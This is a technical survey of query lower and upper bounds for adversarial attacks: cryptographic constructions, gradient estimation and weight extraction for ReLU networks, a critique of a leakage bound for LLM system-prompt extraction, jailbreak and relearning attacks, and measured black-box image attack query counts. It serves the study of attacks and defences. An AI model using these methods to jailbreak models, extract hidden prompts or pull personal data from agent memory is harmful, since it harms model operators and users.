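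A transferable attack needs no queries, because the attacker never has to see the target model. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, the later paper by Gluch and colleagues, gives a simple example based on public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a bit but only the holder of a private key can decrypt it. An ordinary input contains a public key, a bit in plain text and an encrypted copy of the same bit. The true class is the encrypted bit, but a model can classify every ordinary input correctly by reading the plain one. The attacker encrypts one random bit and writes an unrelated random bit next to it in plain text. A defender who cannot break the encryption can only guess the class, and cannot tell this input from an ordinary one.

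The attacker can even have fewer resources than the defender. In an example from the 2024 paper, the inputs are points on a circle, the border between the classes is a straight line through the centre, and about half the points are encrypted. The attacker learns the border to within an error of ε from about 1/ε examples, then sends encrypted points close to it. A defender with resources of order 1/ε² still misclassifies a fraction of about 5ε of these inputs. If ε is 1 percent, the defender misclassifies about 5 percent of the attack inputs, compared with roughly 0.1 percent of ordinary inputs. The defender cannot tell that the encrypted points are unusually difficult.

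Some tasks rule out such attacks. Głuch and colleagues show that if the true classifier comes from a family with bounded VC dimension, there is a polynomial-size defence that works even against attackers with unlimited computing power.

The later paper's theorem assumes the quadratic advantage in resources and does not need a watermark as a third option. The proof treats attack and defence as a game in which each side chooses a circuit of size s. The better-placed side has a nearly optimal strategy that mixes roughly s of these circuits, and combining them into one gives a circuit of size about s². The 2024 theorem also implies a choice between attack and defence, but with weaker guarantees. In one comparison, attacks that cause the same error rate could change how often a defender flags inputs by up to 58 percentage points under the 2024 theorem, but by at most 2 under the later one.

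If the defence exists, it works even when the attacker has a copy of the model, so further queries would not help her. But it may require a great deal of computation. Głuch and colleagues suggest that a defender should perform about T² operations against an attacker who performs T. If both have computers that run a trillion operations a second, the defender would need about 32,000 years to counter one second of the attacker's work.

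For tasks with many valid answers, such as generating text, more computing power does not always make an attack transferable. The defence for classification flags an input when two models disagree, because at least one must be wrong. If a question has many valid answers, both models could be right, so their disagreement does not prove an error.

Gluch and colleagues use this to build a task with neither a transferable attack nor a defence when the resource gap is slightly less than quadratic. Each input is a stage of a long calculation that nobody can speed up by working in parallel, and a valid answer is a later stage. Encryption hides from the model how far the calculation has gone. The attacker feeds each of the model's answers back in as the next input. If training used S operations, the model runs out of valid answers after at most about √S queries, which is on the order of a million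 when S = 10^12.

No fixed model can withstand this attack. But a defender who continues the calculation for about √S more steps after seeing the input can answer correctly, so no single attack fools every defender. The result depends on several cryptographic assumptions. It is not known whether every generative task has an attack or a defence at a larger gap, or whether some classification task has neither at a smaller gap.

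### When learning is the hard part

Cryptography can also make a robust classifier hard to learn. In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) describe a task in which the learner has to tell truly random strings from the output of a generator that stretches a short random seed into a long string. Someone who knows the two prime factors of a certain large number can build an efficient classifier that works even after an attacker has moved the input by a distance comparable to the input's own length. The number of examples that suffices to identify this classifier, given unlimited computation, is proportional to the length of the seed. But under a standard assumption about numbers whose factors are unknown, every efficient learner does little better than guessing on at least one task of this type.

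Bubeck and colleagues then add one coordinate that reveals the class. An efficient learner can classify ordinary inputs accurately by reading that coordinate, but an attacker can fool it without any queries by changing the coordinate slightly. Efficient learners still cannot do much better than guessing on inputs that an attacker may change. This strengthens the result of *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, which covered only one type of learner and much smaller perturbations.

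Hard learning therefore does not imply that the attacker's search is hard, but both can be hard for the same task. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* combines its signatures with a task that no efficient learner can solve robustly. Attackers with unlimited computing power can then fool any classifier that an efficient learner produces, but the task has a classifier that resists every efficient attacker.

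## ReLU networks that provably need few queries

A designer who chooses a network's weights can hide errors that take exponentially many queries to find. If the weights are random, almost every input has an adversarial example nearby, and an attacker with score access can find it with little more than d queries. So no large lower bound can hold for all deep networks, or even for most choices of their weights.

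### Linear pieces

A ReLU network consists of layers of units. Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 if not. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the whole calculation is linear, so

f(x + δ) = f(x) + g₁δ₁ + … + g_dδ_d,

where f is the score and g its gradient. The input space is a patchwork of such linear pieces, each with its own gradient. With two classes, the sign of f determines the predicted class.

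Inside one piece, d + 1 score queries recover the gradient exactly. Take the network

f(x) = 2 max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) − max(0, x₁ − x₂).

At (0.9, 0.5) both units are active and the score is 0.4. Increasing the first coordinate by 0.1 raises the score to 0.5, and increasing the second by 0.1 instead raises it to 0.7. Dividing each change in score by 0.1 gives the gradient (1, 3) after three queries. If a server returns probabilities instead of raw scores, the attacker can usually recover the difference between two scores by taking the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

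A white-box attack that uses T gradients therefore needs at most T(d + 1) score queries, if the scores are precise enough. For a 32 by 32 colour image, d is 3,072, so an attack with ten gradients takes at most 30,730 queries. A lower bound above T(d + 1) score queries can hold only for networks on which gradient attacks with T gradients fail.

### Why random networks have close errors

For a network with random weights, an adversarial example here means a nearby input to which the network gives a different answer, because the network has no task that defines a correct one.

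Suppose the network has no constant terms (biases). Then f(x) is exactly the dot product of g and x. With random weights, g points in an essentially random direction, and in d dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to x, with a cosine of about 1/√d. The output is therefore small compared with the gradient:

|f(x)| ≈ ‖g‖ ‖x‖ / √d.

If the score kept falling at the same rate, it would reach zero after a distance of |f(x)|/‖g‖, or about ‖x‖/√d. For the small colour image this distance is 1.8 percent of the input's length, and about 95 percent of inputs would need no more than 3.6 percent.

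The remaining step is to show that the gradient stays nearly the same over this distance. A unit switches on or off only if its weighted sum was already close to zero. With one hidden layer and 3,072 inputs, a move of 3.6 percent of the input's length switches about 1.1 percent of the units, which changes the gradient by about 15 percent of its length.

*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ2 Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proved a theorem of this kind for an attack that follows the gradient in many small steps. The proof requires only that the gradient stays large along the way, even if its direction changes. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) showed that one step is enough for networks with one hidden layer. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett,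 Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended this to more layers. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) covered convolutional networks, which are common for images, but only with smooth units in place of ReLUs.

| Theorem | Number of layers | Width condition | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | fixed | each layer much narrower than the one before | many small steps |
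| Bubeck and colleagues | one hidden layer | at least order d log² d units, but fewer than about e^(d^0.24) | one step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | fixed | narrowest layer wider than a certain power of the logarithm of the widest | one step |
| Daniely and Mehalel | fixed | number of channels does not grow too much between layers | one step |

In each case the perturbation is of order ‖x‖/√d, up to a logarithmic factor in the first row. Daniely and Mehalel report that later work removed the width condition for fully connected networks.

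The depth condition cannot simply be dropped, because very deep random networks can have no adversarial examples to find. Bartlett and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 90 percent, a random network with at least d³ layers of suitable width gives nearly the same score to all inputs of the same length. It has no adversarial examples only because it puts every input in the same class. For the small colour image, d³ is about 29 billion.

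The constants in these proofs are far from practical. The multi-layer proof requires the narrowest layer to be at least (Cℓ log d_max)^(240ℓ), where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, d_max the largest width and C a constant. Even with ℓ = C = 1, an input would need more than 10^780 coordinates. Experiments suggest that the effect appears in much smaller networks. Bubeck and colleagues tested random networks with one hidden layer on 10,000 inputs for each size. When the input dimension and the width were both above 50, a single gradient step changed the answer on all of them. Networks with up to six hidden layers showed the same effect, but at larger sizes.

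### How accurate the measured gradient must be

The theorems assume that the attacker knows the gradient, but she has to measure it by changing each coordinate by an amount t. If a ReLU switches on or off during one of these changes, the measurement is no longer exact.

A very small t makes switching unlikely. Bubeck and colleagues show that the chance of a given unit switching anywhere within a distance t of the input is at most about 2t. For an input with 3,072 coordinates of typical size 1 and a network with 200,000 hidden units, setting t = 10^−9 keeps the chance that any unit switches during any of the queries below 0.05 percent. At this t, 64-bit arithmetic still gives about four correct digits in each entry of the gradient.

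She can also use a much larger t, because she doesn't need the exact gradient. With t = 1 in the same network, the error is about 9 percent of the gradient's length. This error is spread over all directions, so the step she needs is less than 1 percent longer. Rounding the scores to three decimal places adds an error of about 3 percent. The attack therefore takes 3,073 queries, plus the final submission.

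An attacker with a larger perturbation budget doesn't need the whole gradient. She can measure and move only m coordinates, which increases the required distance from about ‖x‖/√d to about ‖x‖/√m. With a budget of 10 percent of the input's length, around 400 queries are enough for about 95 percent of inputs, regardless of the dimension d, as long as d is well above 400.

An attacker can use the same set of queries for nearly all inputs. Bubeck and colleagues note that, for their ReLU network, the attacker can replace the gradient with a direction that does not depend on the input x. This direction is the sum of the hidden units' weight vectors, each multiplied by the unit's output weight. Since max(0, s) − max(0, −s) = s, the i-th entry of the sum is proportional to f(eᵢ) − f(−eᵢ), where eᵢ is 1 in coordinate i and 0 elsewhere. The attacker can therefore compute the direction from 2d queries,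 or 6,144 for the small colour image. Steps in this direction have to be about 1.4 times as long as steps along the gradient.

An attacker who sees only labels can measure the gradient's direction only on the decision boundary. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) does this by stepping slightly off the boundary and using a binary search along each coordinate to find the way back. At 20 steps per search, this takes about 61,000 queries for 3,072 coordinates. In a random network with one hidden layer, the direction measured halfway between x and an unrelated input is close enough to the gradient at x that a step along it has to be only about a third longer than a step along the gradient itself.

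### Recovering the weights

An attacker can also use her queries to reconstruct the network, then run any white-box attack on the copy. If the copy is exact, the number of queries used to build it is an upper bound on the number needed for any kind of attack on that network, however many inputs she wants to change.

A unit switches on or off at the border between two linear pieces. In a network with one hidden layer, the gradient jumps there by a multiple of that unit's weights. Measuring the gradient on both sides, with 2(d + 1) score queries, therefore reveals the weights up to a common factor, which may be negative. The attacker finds the border by moving along a line until the slope suddenly changes. In a deeper network, she recovers the first layer, calculates its outputs and uses them as the inputs to the next layer.

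*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) used about 3 million score queries to copy a 100,000-parameter network trained on MNIST. The copy's score differed from the original's by at most 2^−25 on any input. Copying a smaller network with 4,000 parameters took about 371,000 queries. Measuring one gradient on MNIST takes 785 queries, so copying the larger network takes fewer queries than measuring one gradient per image when there are more than about 3,800 images.

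That method could take exponential computing time to work out which side of each border makes the unit active. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) reduced this to polynomial time and applied the improved method to a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers and about 1.2 million parameters. The improvement makes no difference in principle to query bounds.

An attacker who sees only labels cannot see the slope, but the decision boundary bends wherever it crosses from one linear piece to another. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) describes the first attack of this type. Later that year, Carlini and colleagues published the first one that also runs in polynomial time. They applied it to a CIFAR-10 network with 935,370 parameters and 52 percent accuracy. A few thousand bends were enough for the early layers, but the later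 layers could require millions.

To save time, the experiment calculated gradients from the network's own weights and assumed that all earlier layers were already known exactly, so it was not a complete black-box attack. Measuring the boundary on both sides of a million bends, with 3,071 searches per side and 40 steps per search, would take about 250 billion queries. Polynomial growth in the number of queries is therefore not enough to make an attack practical.

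The number of queries needed may not even be polynomial in the network's depth. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) trained networks with 20 layers and found units that were active on almost every input. The chance of seeing the rarest switch between active and inactive fell exponentially with depth. If a unit switches off on only one input in a billion, an attacker who samples inputs at random needs about a billion of them to see it switch. Ignoring such a unit causes errors in every later layer. They instead infer its effect from the next layer, which gives a copy that is correct as long as the unit stays active.

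In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) carried out the first complete label-only extraction attack on trained deep ReLU networks. Their new method for finding each unit's active side reuses data from earlier steps and usually needs no further queries. The networks had four or six hidden layers of only 16 units each. The extracted copies agreed with the originals on more than 98 percent of 100,000 Gaussian noise inputs. Because the test used noise, it does not show how often an adversarial image made for a copy would fool the original.

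All these attacks assume that the attacker knows the architecture and can submit any list of real numbers, and that the network computes with high precision. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) rules these attacks out for its own larger convolutional networks, which use 16-bit arithmetic. Limited precision matters less to an attacker who only wants a rough gradient, since she can take larger steps.

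### The same architecture with a hidden error

A ReLU network can also contain the hidden dip that takes exponentially many queries to find. If distance is measured in the ℓ1 norm, the margin min(γ, L‖z − c‖₁) equals

γ − max(0, γ − L Σᵢ [max(0, zᵢ − cᵢ) + max(0, cᵢ − zᵢ)]).

This network has 2d units in the first hidden layer and one in the second, which makes 6,145 hidden units for the small colour image. Copying units and reducing their output weights can widen either layer without changing the function.

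Measuring the gradient does not help, since it is zero outside the dip. Weight recovery also fails because the last hidden unit is inactive outside the dip, which keeps the units that encode the position c from affecting any score the attacker sees. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their method can fail on a network built to resist it, or when a unit does not affect the decision boundary.

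The upper and lower bounds are therefore compatible. The random-weight theorems allow a small probability of failure, and networks with a hidden error are among the failures. The random models also omit the biases that the dip uses to store c. A lower bound for ReLU networks has to restrict the weights, because width and depth alone do not determine whether an attack takes a few thousand queries or exponentially many.

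The same applies to networks built around a secret. A unit that recognises a 64-bit pattern activates on only one in 2^64 random inputs. Ito and colleagues would classify it as "dead" and leave it out of the copy, which would then agree with the original on almost every input but lack the planted error.

### Trained weights

Daniely and Schacham prove one theorem that applies to any weights with certain properties, so it could cover trained weights, which are neither random nor chosen to hide an error. Each layer must still respond strongly in every output direction when most of its inputs are switched off, and must not stretch any input too much. At the input under attack, enough units must be clearly active and the output must be small, at most about 2.6 for an MNIST image scaled to length 28.

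Training may break the last condition, because it pushes scores away from zero on the training data. But the gradient can grow too, as it did in the ResNet-56 that Brau and colleagues plotted, so scores further from zero do not guarantee a larger distance to the nearest error.

Daniely and Schacham also trained networks with two to eight layers to separate even from odd MNIST digits. Every hidden layer had 100 units, so the networks did not meet the theorem's condition that widths shrink. Gradient descent still found an adversarial example within a few units of distance for most of 1,000 images. The images had a Euclidean norm of 28, and the predicted distance was on the order of 1. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks stay as close to linear as random ones.

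A single step may not be enough against a network trained on adversarial examples. Bubeck and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which this training made networks fairly robust to one-step attacks, but attacks with several steps still succeeded. An attacker with score access can measure a new gradient after each step. On MNIST, 40 steps would take 31,400 queries, though she can reduce this by finding only some of the gradient's signs.

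## Bits leaked per reply in attacks on language models

A language model's reply to an attacker can be thousands of words long, and some services also return the model's reasoning or the probabilities of its words. *Bits Leaked per Query*, which Masahiro Kaneko and Timothy Baldwin published in October 2025, applies bit counting to attacks on language models. It gives a minimum number of queries that depends only on how often the attacker may fail and how much each reply reveals. But the proof contains an error, and the formula fails even for a secret with two possible values.

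Let T be what the attacker wants to find out, such as a hidden text, and Z everything she sees in one reply. The leak I(Z;T) is the mutual information between them, in bits. Kaneko and Baldwin claim that an attacker with failure rate ε needs at least

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I(Z;T)

queries. If each reply leaks 0.1 bits and she may fail 1 percent of the time, that is 67 queries. For an adaptive attacker, I is the largest leak that any single query can produce.

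### A secret of one bit

Suppose the secret is yes or no, with equal probability, and the model reveals it when asked. The reply leaks one bit, and the attacker knows the secret for certain after one query. This example meets every condition of the theorem, yet the formula gives a minimum of 6.6 queries for a failure rate of 1 percent and 19.9 for one in a million. This objection and the others below come from checking the proof, not from a published critique.

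The proof begins with Fano's inequality, which limits how much uncertainty about T can remain if the attacker's guess is usually right. The secret starts with H(T) bits of uncertainty, and N replies remove at most N × I of them, so

H(T) − N × I ≤ an entropy term that depends on ε.

Kaneko and Baldwin note that this term is less than log₂(1/ε) and conclude that N × I is at least log₂(1/ε). But that bound on the term implies only that N × I is more than H(T) − log₂(1/ε). For the yes/no secret, this lower bound is 1 − 6.6 = −5.6 bits, which rules nothing out. The conference version contains the same step.

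### What Fano's inequality gives

*An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) explains the inequality with two questions: whether a guess is right and, if not, what the true value is. Suppose the attacker has guessed a secret with K possible values and is wrong with probability ε. Finding out whether the guess is right takes h(ε) bits, where h is the binary entropy. If it is wrong, finding the true value takes at most log₂(K − 1) more bits. The attacker's remaining uncertainty is therefore at most h(ε) + ε log₂(K − 1) bits, and the replies must have removed the rest of her initial uncertainty.

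For a yes/no secret the last term is zero, so

N ≥ (H(T) − h(ε)) / I.

In the example this is 0.92, or one query in whole numbers. For K equally likely values, a slightly looser version is

N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I.

Kaneko and Baldwin derive this second bound too, but then replace its numerator with log₂(1/ε), on the condition that K is large enough. At a failure rate of 1 percent, K must be at least 211. The replacement is valid under that condition, but it discards the size of the secret. With a leak of at most 0.1 bits per query, the two bounds are:

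| Secret | Published formula, ε = 1% | Fano, ε = 1% | Published formula, ε = 1 in a million | Fano, ε = 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 67 | 10 | 200 | 10 |
| 1,024 values | 67 | 89 | 200 | 90 |
| A million values | 67 | 188 | 200 | 190 |
| 64 random bits | 67 | 624 | 200 | 630 |

The Fano bound grows mainly with the size of the secret, while the published formula grows mainly with how reliable the attacker has to be.

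Kaneko and Baldwin make a similar error for secrets on a continuous scale. They write that log₂(1/ε) becomes the dominant term as ε shrinks, but the bound given by their inequality approaches a constant. If the attacker must locate a number between 0 and 1 to within 0.001, the bound is about 8.5 bits in total, however small ε is.

For long secrets, the published formula can give far too few queries. Suppose a model quotes its hidden 1,000-bit instructions in full in one reply out of 100, at random, and otherwise reveals nothing. It leaks an average of 10 bits per query. For a 1 percent failure rate, the published formula gives less than one query and the Fano bound gives 99. The attacker needs 459, because she learns nothing until a reply contains the instructions.

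### The leak can grow during an attack

Even the corrected bounds require care when the attacker bases her queries on earlier answers. Scarlett and Cevher warn that even if all values of the secret are equally likely at the start, they may not be after she has seen some answers. A query that would have revealed little at first can then reveal a lot.

Suppose a secret consists of a random 4-bit folder number and a random 64-bit password. One query returns the folder number. Each of the 16 other queries names a different folder and returns the password if that folder is right. At the start, the folder query leaks 4 bits, and each password query leaks only 4.3 bits on average because it will probably name the wrong folder. With 4.3 bits as the maximum leak, the Fano bound gives a minimum of 16 queries for a 1 percent failure rate. But the attacker needs only two, one to get the folder number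 and one to get the password.

The bound is correct if I is the largest leak across all states of knowledge the attacker could reach, as Naghshvar and Javidi (2012) define it in *Active sequential hypothesis testing*. In this example, that maximum is 64 bits, so the bound is two queries.

### Unreliable replies

If replies are unreliable, the number of queries can grow with log(1/ε), but dividing log(1/ε) by the mutual information does not give the correct minimum. Suppose each reply about a yes/no secret is independently right three times out of four. Each reply leaks 0.19 bits, so the published formula gives a minimum of 36 queries for a 1 percent failure rate. But a majority vote over 19 replies is wrong less than 1 percent of the time. An attacker who stops as soon as one answer leads by five needs only about ten queries on average and is wrong 0.4 percent of the time.

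The Fano bound of five queries is valid here but low. Naghshvar and Javidi prove a bound with two main terms. The first is the uncertainty the attacker must remove, divided by the maximum mutual information. The second grows with the logarithm of the confidence she needs, divided by the maximum Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the average strength of the evidence a reply gives for the truth over a false alternative. In this example the divergence is 0.79 bits, about four times the mutual information. Dividing log₂(100) by it gives 8.4, close to the ten queries used by the attacker who stops early. When one reply settles the question, the divergence is infinite and the second term disappears.

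Kaneko and Baldwin use the same kind of stopping rule to argue that their bound is tight. But their appendix defines the mutual information as the average log-likelihood ratio, which is a divergence, so "mutual information" refers to different quantities in the upper and lower bounds.

### Seven models and three kinds of attack

Kaneko and Baldwin tested three kinds of attack on seven models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. In system-prompt leakage, the attacker tries to recover a developer's hidden instructions. In a jailbreak, the attacker tries to make the model produce harmful text, and in relearning, to recover text that the model has been trained to forget. They counted a recovery as successful if its similarity to the original text was at least 0.80 on a standard measure, and a jailbreak as successful if an automatic safety classifier flagged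 the reply.

The attacker saw the answer alone or with logits (the scores behind the word probabilities), the visible reasoning, or both. Two adaptive methods used earlier replies to choose the next query, while a non-adaptive method only paraphrased its starting requests. Every attack stopped after at most 2,000 queries.

Adaptive attacks needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the answer, about a hundred with logits and a few dozen with the visible reasoning. The paper's conclusion describes the drop for jailbreaks as "thousands of queries to tens", although no attack could use more than 2,000. The query counts were measured, so they do not depend on the faulty theorem.

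Kaneko and Baldwin then plotted the number of queries against the estimated leak, both on logarithmic scales. The formula predicts a slope of −1, since doubling the leak should halve the number of queries. Across the seven models, the average slopes ranged from −0.97 to −1.03 for the adaptive attacks and from −0.32 to 0.26 for the non-adaptive attack. Kaneko and Baldwin report that no adaptive slope differed significantly from −1, but their table gives p = 0.039 for one of the DeepSeek-R1 regressions, which is unsurprising given the number of tests.

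They also made the models' word choices less random, which reduced the estimated leak and increased the number of queries. The slope stayed near −1.

### Why the slope may be built in

T can be an entire hidden text in the theory, but in the experiments it is a yes/no label for whether an attack worked. I(Z;T) cannot exceed the entropy of this label, which is at most one bit and much less if success is rare. A low success rate therefore keeps the leak small and also makes the attack take more queries.

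Consider an attacker who learns nothing from earlier replies and succeeds with the same probability each time:

| Chance of success per query | Largest possible leak about the label | Queries for a 99% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.011 bits | 4,603 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.081 bits | 459 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.469 bits | 44 |

A line fitted to these three points on logarithmic scales has a slope of about −1.25, whereas the published slope is −1. Still, this simple model shows that a strong inverse relation can appear even when the attacker does not use the leaked information.

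The non-adaptive attack ignores the logits, so revealing them cannot change its number of queries, even if the estimated leak rises. Its flat slopes therefore do not contradict this explanation. Reporting the share of successful replies in each setting would help show how much of the relation comes from the success rate alone.

Another problem with the jailbreak results is that the reply alone determines the label T, because the safety classifier computes T from the reply. The true leak therefore equals the entropy of T, and adding logits or reasoning cannot increase it unless the success rate changes. Kaneko and Baldwin report that these signals add about 0.5 bits per query. For jailbreaks, such an increase must come from a different success rate or from an estimator that does better with more input.

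A jailbreak also aims to force a model to produce a forbidden output, which *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) distinguishes from inferring information. If a model complies with every harmful request, the success label is always yes, so its entropy and the leak are both zero. The published formula then gives an infinite number of queries, even though one query is enough to defeat the model.

Kaneko and Baldwin also write that the number of queries grows roughly like 1/ε when replies leak almost no information. For independent attempts with a fixed chance of success, as in random testing for rare failures, the number grows only with log(1/ε).

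### Measuring the leak

Kaneko and Baldwin estimated the leak by training a neural network to tell matching pairs of replies and labels from mismatched ones. They used three estimators, each designed to give a lower bound on the mutual information, and took the largest as a conservative value. But the largest of three noisy estimates tends to be too high. If an estimate is too low, the plotted minimum number of queries is too high. *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from Kaneko and Baldwin's university, MBZUAI, acknowledges that the leak estimates are approximations.

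Measuring the leak about an entire hidden text would match the theory better, but large leaks are hard to measure. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester, 2018) proves that, without assumptions about the distribution, no method can guarantee a high-confidence lower bound above order ln n from n samples. *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (2019) shows that two of the three estimators can need batches that grow exponentially with the mutual information. A 10-bit leak could need batches of roughly 1,000 examples, while Kaneko and Baldwin used 32. Neither problem matters much for a yes/no label, because the leak about it is at most one bit.

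### Later uses of the formula

No correction appears to have been published as of December 2026, and at least one later paper, *Spore* (Cui, Yue and colleagues, 2026), uses the formula unchanged. Its attack extracts personal data from the memory of AI agents. Against GPT-5.4, the version with access only to the reply succeeded 69 percent of the time on the first attempt and 94 percent within five. Cui, Yue and colleagues plot the logarithm of the failure rate against the number of queries and interpret the slope as the leak, which is more than one bit per query for GPT-5.4.

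That slope measures how quickly repeated attempts succeed, not how much a reply reveals. A random ten-digit phone number contains about 33 bits. A single successful reply in this attack narrows the number to at most 20 candidates, so it reveals about 29 bits.

*Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) calculates the number of queries needed to recover a full secret by dividing the secret's entropy by the information leaked per query. It notes that one query may be enough if the model answers a direct question.

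*Reversibility-Verified De-identification for Cloud-Local LLM Inference* (2026) uses the full form of Fano's inequality to calculate the minimum leak from an attacker's success rate. If an attribute has ten equally likely values and an attacker guesses it correctly 60 percent of the time, the text she saw must have leaked at least 1.08 bits about it. This calculation needs no neural estimate of the mutual information, but it can underestimate the leak if the attacker is weak.

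## The bounds set against attacks on trained image networks

Recent attacks fool ordinary image networks with a few dozen queries, but some of the lower bounds have hundreds of digits. The proofs are correct, so either these networks don't satisfy an assumption of the bounds or the attackers have an easier goal than the one the bounds address, and the measurements help to show which.

### Measured query counts

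*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) describes a score attack called RIBA. For each image, a network with six hidden units learns to predict how well a perturbation will work, and RIBA uses these predictions to improve its proposed perturbation 120 times between queries. *STROKE* (2026) covers parts of the image instead, so its budget is the area it may cover.

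*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents DPAttack, a label-only attack that uses the image to choose a starting direction and then flips the signs of groups of pixels. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, present PARS-OPT, which is also label-only but uses surrogate models to guide its search. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, ran the Square attack on an adversarially trained network, meaning one whose training data included adversarial examples.

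| Access | Network | Attack | Norm and budget | Query limit | Success | Queries used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | RIBA | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 10,000 | 100% | median 50 |
| Scores | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | STROKE | 5% of the area | 5,000 | 100% | mean 56 |
| Scores | ImageNet, Inception-v3 | Square | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 10,000 | 99.6% | mean 221 |
| Scores | CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | Square | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 500 | 32% | – |
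| Labels | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | DPAttack | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 100 | 66% | median 20 |
| Labels | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | DPAttack | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 3,000 | 100% | median 39 |
| Labels | ImageNet, CLIP | PARS-OPT | ℓ2, 0.032 × √d | 10,000 | 78.8% | – |

In every row, an attack succeeds if the network outputs any wrong class. The Inception-v3 result comes from Krone and colleagues. The 32 percent for the adversarially trained network includes the 14 percent of images that the network misclassifies without an attack.

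Liu and colleagues also attacked adversarially trained networks, using up to 1,000 label queries per image. The better version of DPAttack fooled the networks on 50.5 percent of ImageNet images and 22.5 percent of CIFAR-10 images. HopSkipJump, a widely used label-only attack from 2020, fooled them on 10.5 and 4.5 percent.

According to *Random Logit Scaling*, the best score attacks need dozens of queries and label-only attacks need thousands. DPAttack has largely closed this gap for ℓ∞ attacks that accept any wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues needed 2.7 million label queries in 2018, but they were targeting a class chosen in advance, which is much harder.

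For less studied kinds of access, the measured query counts may be far higher than necessary. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 attacks and found little work on services that return only the few highest scores. They built stronger attacks for this case, but these still did worse than the best label-only attacks, so an attacker could have done better by ignoring the scores.

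### Flat scores and rare errors

The exponential bound for the hidden dip assumes that the scores are flat except around one tiny error. An attack can succeed after 50 queries only if the scores slope towards errors or errors are common, and both seem true of standard networks. Flat scores would give RIBA no information, and a network with six hidden units could not follow a very complicated slope.

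The label-only results show that errors are common in some directions. Without making any queries, DPAttack measures how strongly each spatial frequency varies across the image, adds random noise in the same proportions and keeps only the signs of the resulting changes. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, the nearest error along this direction was at an average ℓ∞ distance of 0.078, compared with 0.363 for Gaussian noise. One version of DPAttack fooled the network on 20.5 percent of images within five queries at a perturbation limit of 0.05. If each image had a single hidden dip and the perturbation limit were five times the certified radius, five queries would succeed with a probability below 1 in 10^45,000.

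If the gradient signs for a 224 by 224 colour image are independent and random, getting 60 percent of them right takes 4,373 bits of information. DPAttack's median successful attack uses 39 labels, which provide at most 39 bits. The attacker must therefore need fewer correct signs or be able to predict some of them from the image. Liu and colleagues found that their starting direction matched the true signs better than random directions did.

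They also prove how many random sign vectors are enough to find one whose cosine similarity with the gradient is at least 0.1. For a 50% chance of success on CIFAR-10, their formula gives about 1.5 × 10^13 vectors. This is a loose upper bound for blind guessing. If the gradient's entries are equal in size, the normal approximation gives about 46 million. Neither number is a lower bound for an attacker who uses the answers to earlier queries to choose later ones.

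The half-space bound of Etesami and colleagues does not apply to these attacks either, because it covers only attacks that use labels alone and keep every query within the budget. DPAttack starts with a change that is large enough to fool the network but exceeds the budget, then shrinks it until it fits. RIBA and the Square attack stay within the budget but use the network's scores.

### How close attacks get to the nearest error

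The ℓ2 bound for convex alarm regions concerns an attacker who wants nearly the smallest possible change. For photographs, the alarm region corresponds to the set of inputs that the network assigns to the correct class. In the worst case, an attacker with fewer than d queries cannot guarantee any improvement on the adversarial input she starts with. The Inception-v4 network that Xu and colleagues attacked has 268,203 input coordinates, yet 10,000 label queries reduced the distance a great deal:

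| Attack | Surrogates | Mean ℓ2 distance, 2,000 queries | Mean ℓ2 distance, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | none | 44.53 | 11.65 |
| Biased Boundary Attack | one | 28.44 | 14.19 |
| ARS-OPT | none | 46.60 | 9.30 |
| ARS-OPT, reduced dimension | none | 25.02 | 3.92 |
| PARS-OPT | one | 14.02 | 3.82 |
| PARS-OPT | two | 9.91 | 3.05 |

ARS-OPT is PARS-OPT without the surrogates. A reduced version of ARS-OPT draws random search directions from the space of 56 by 56 colour images, which has 9,408 dimensions instead of 268,203. After 10,000 queries, this reduction improves the result almost as much as adding one surrogate. Good attacks on these networks therefore exist in a much smaller space than the space used in the bound.

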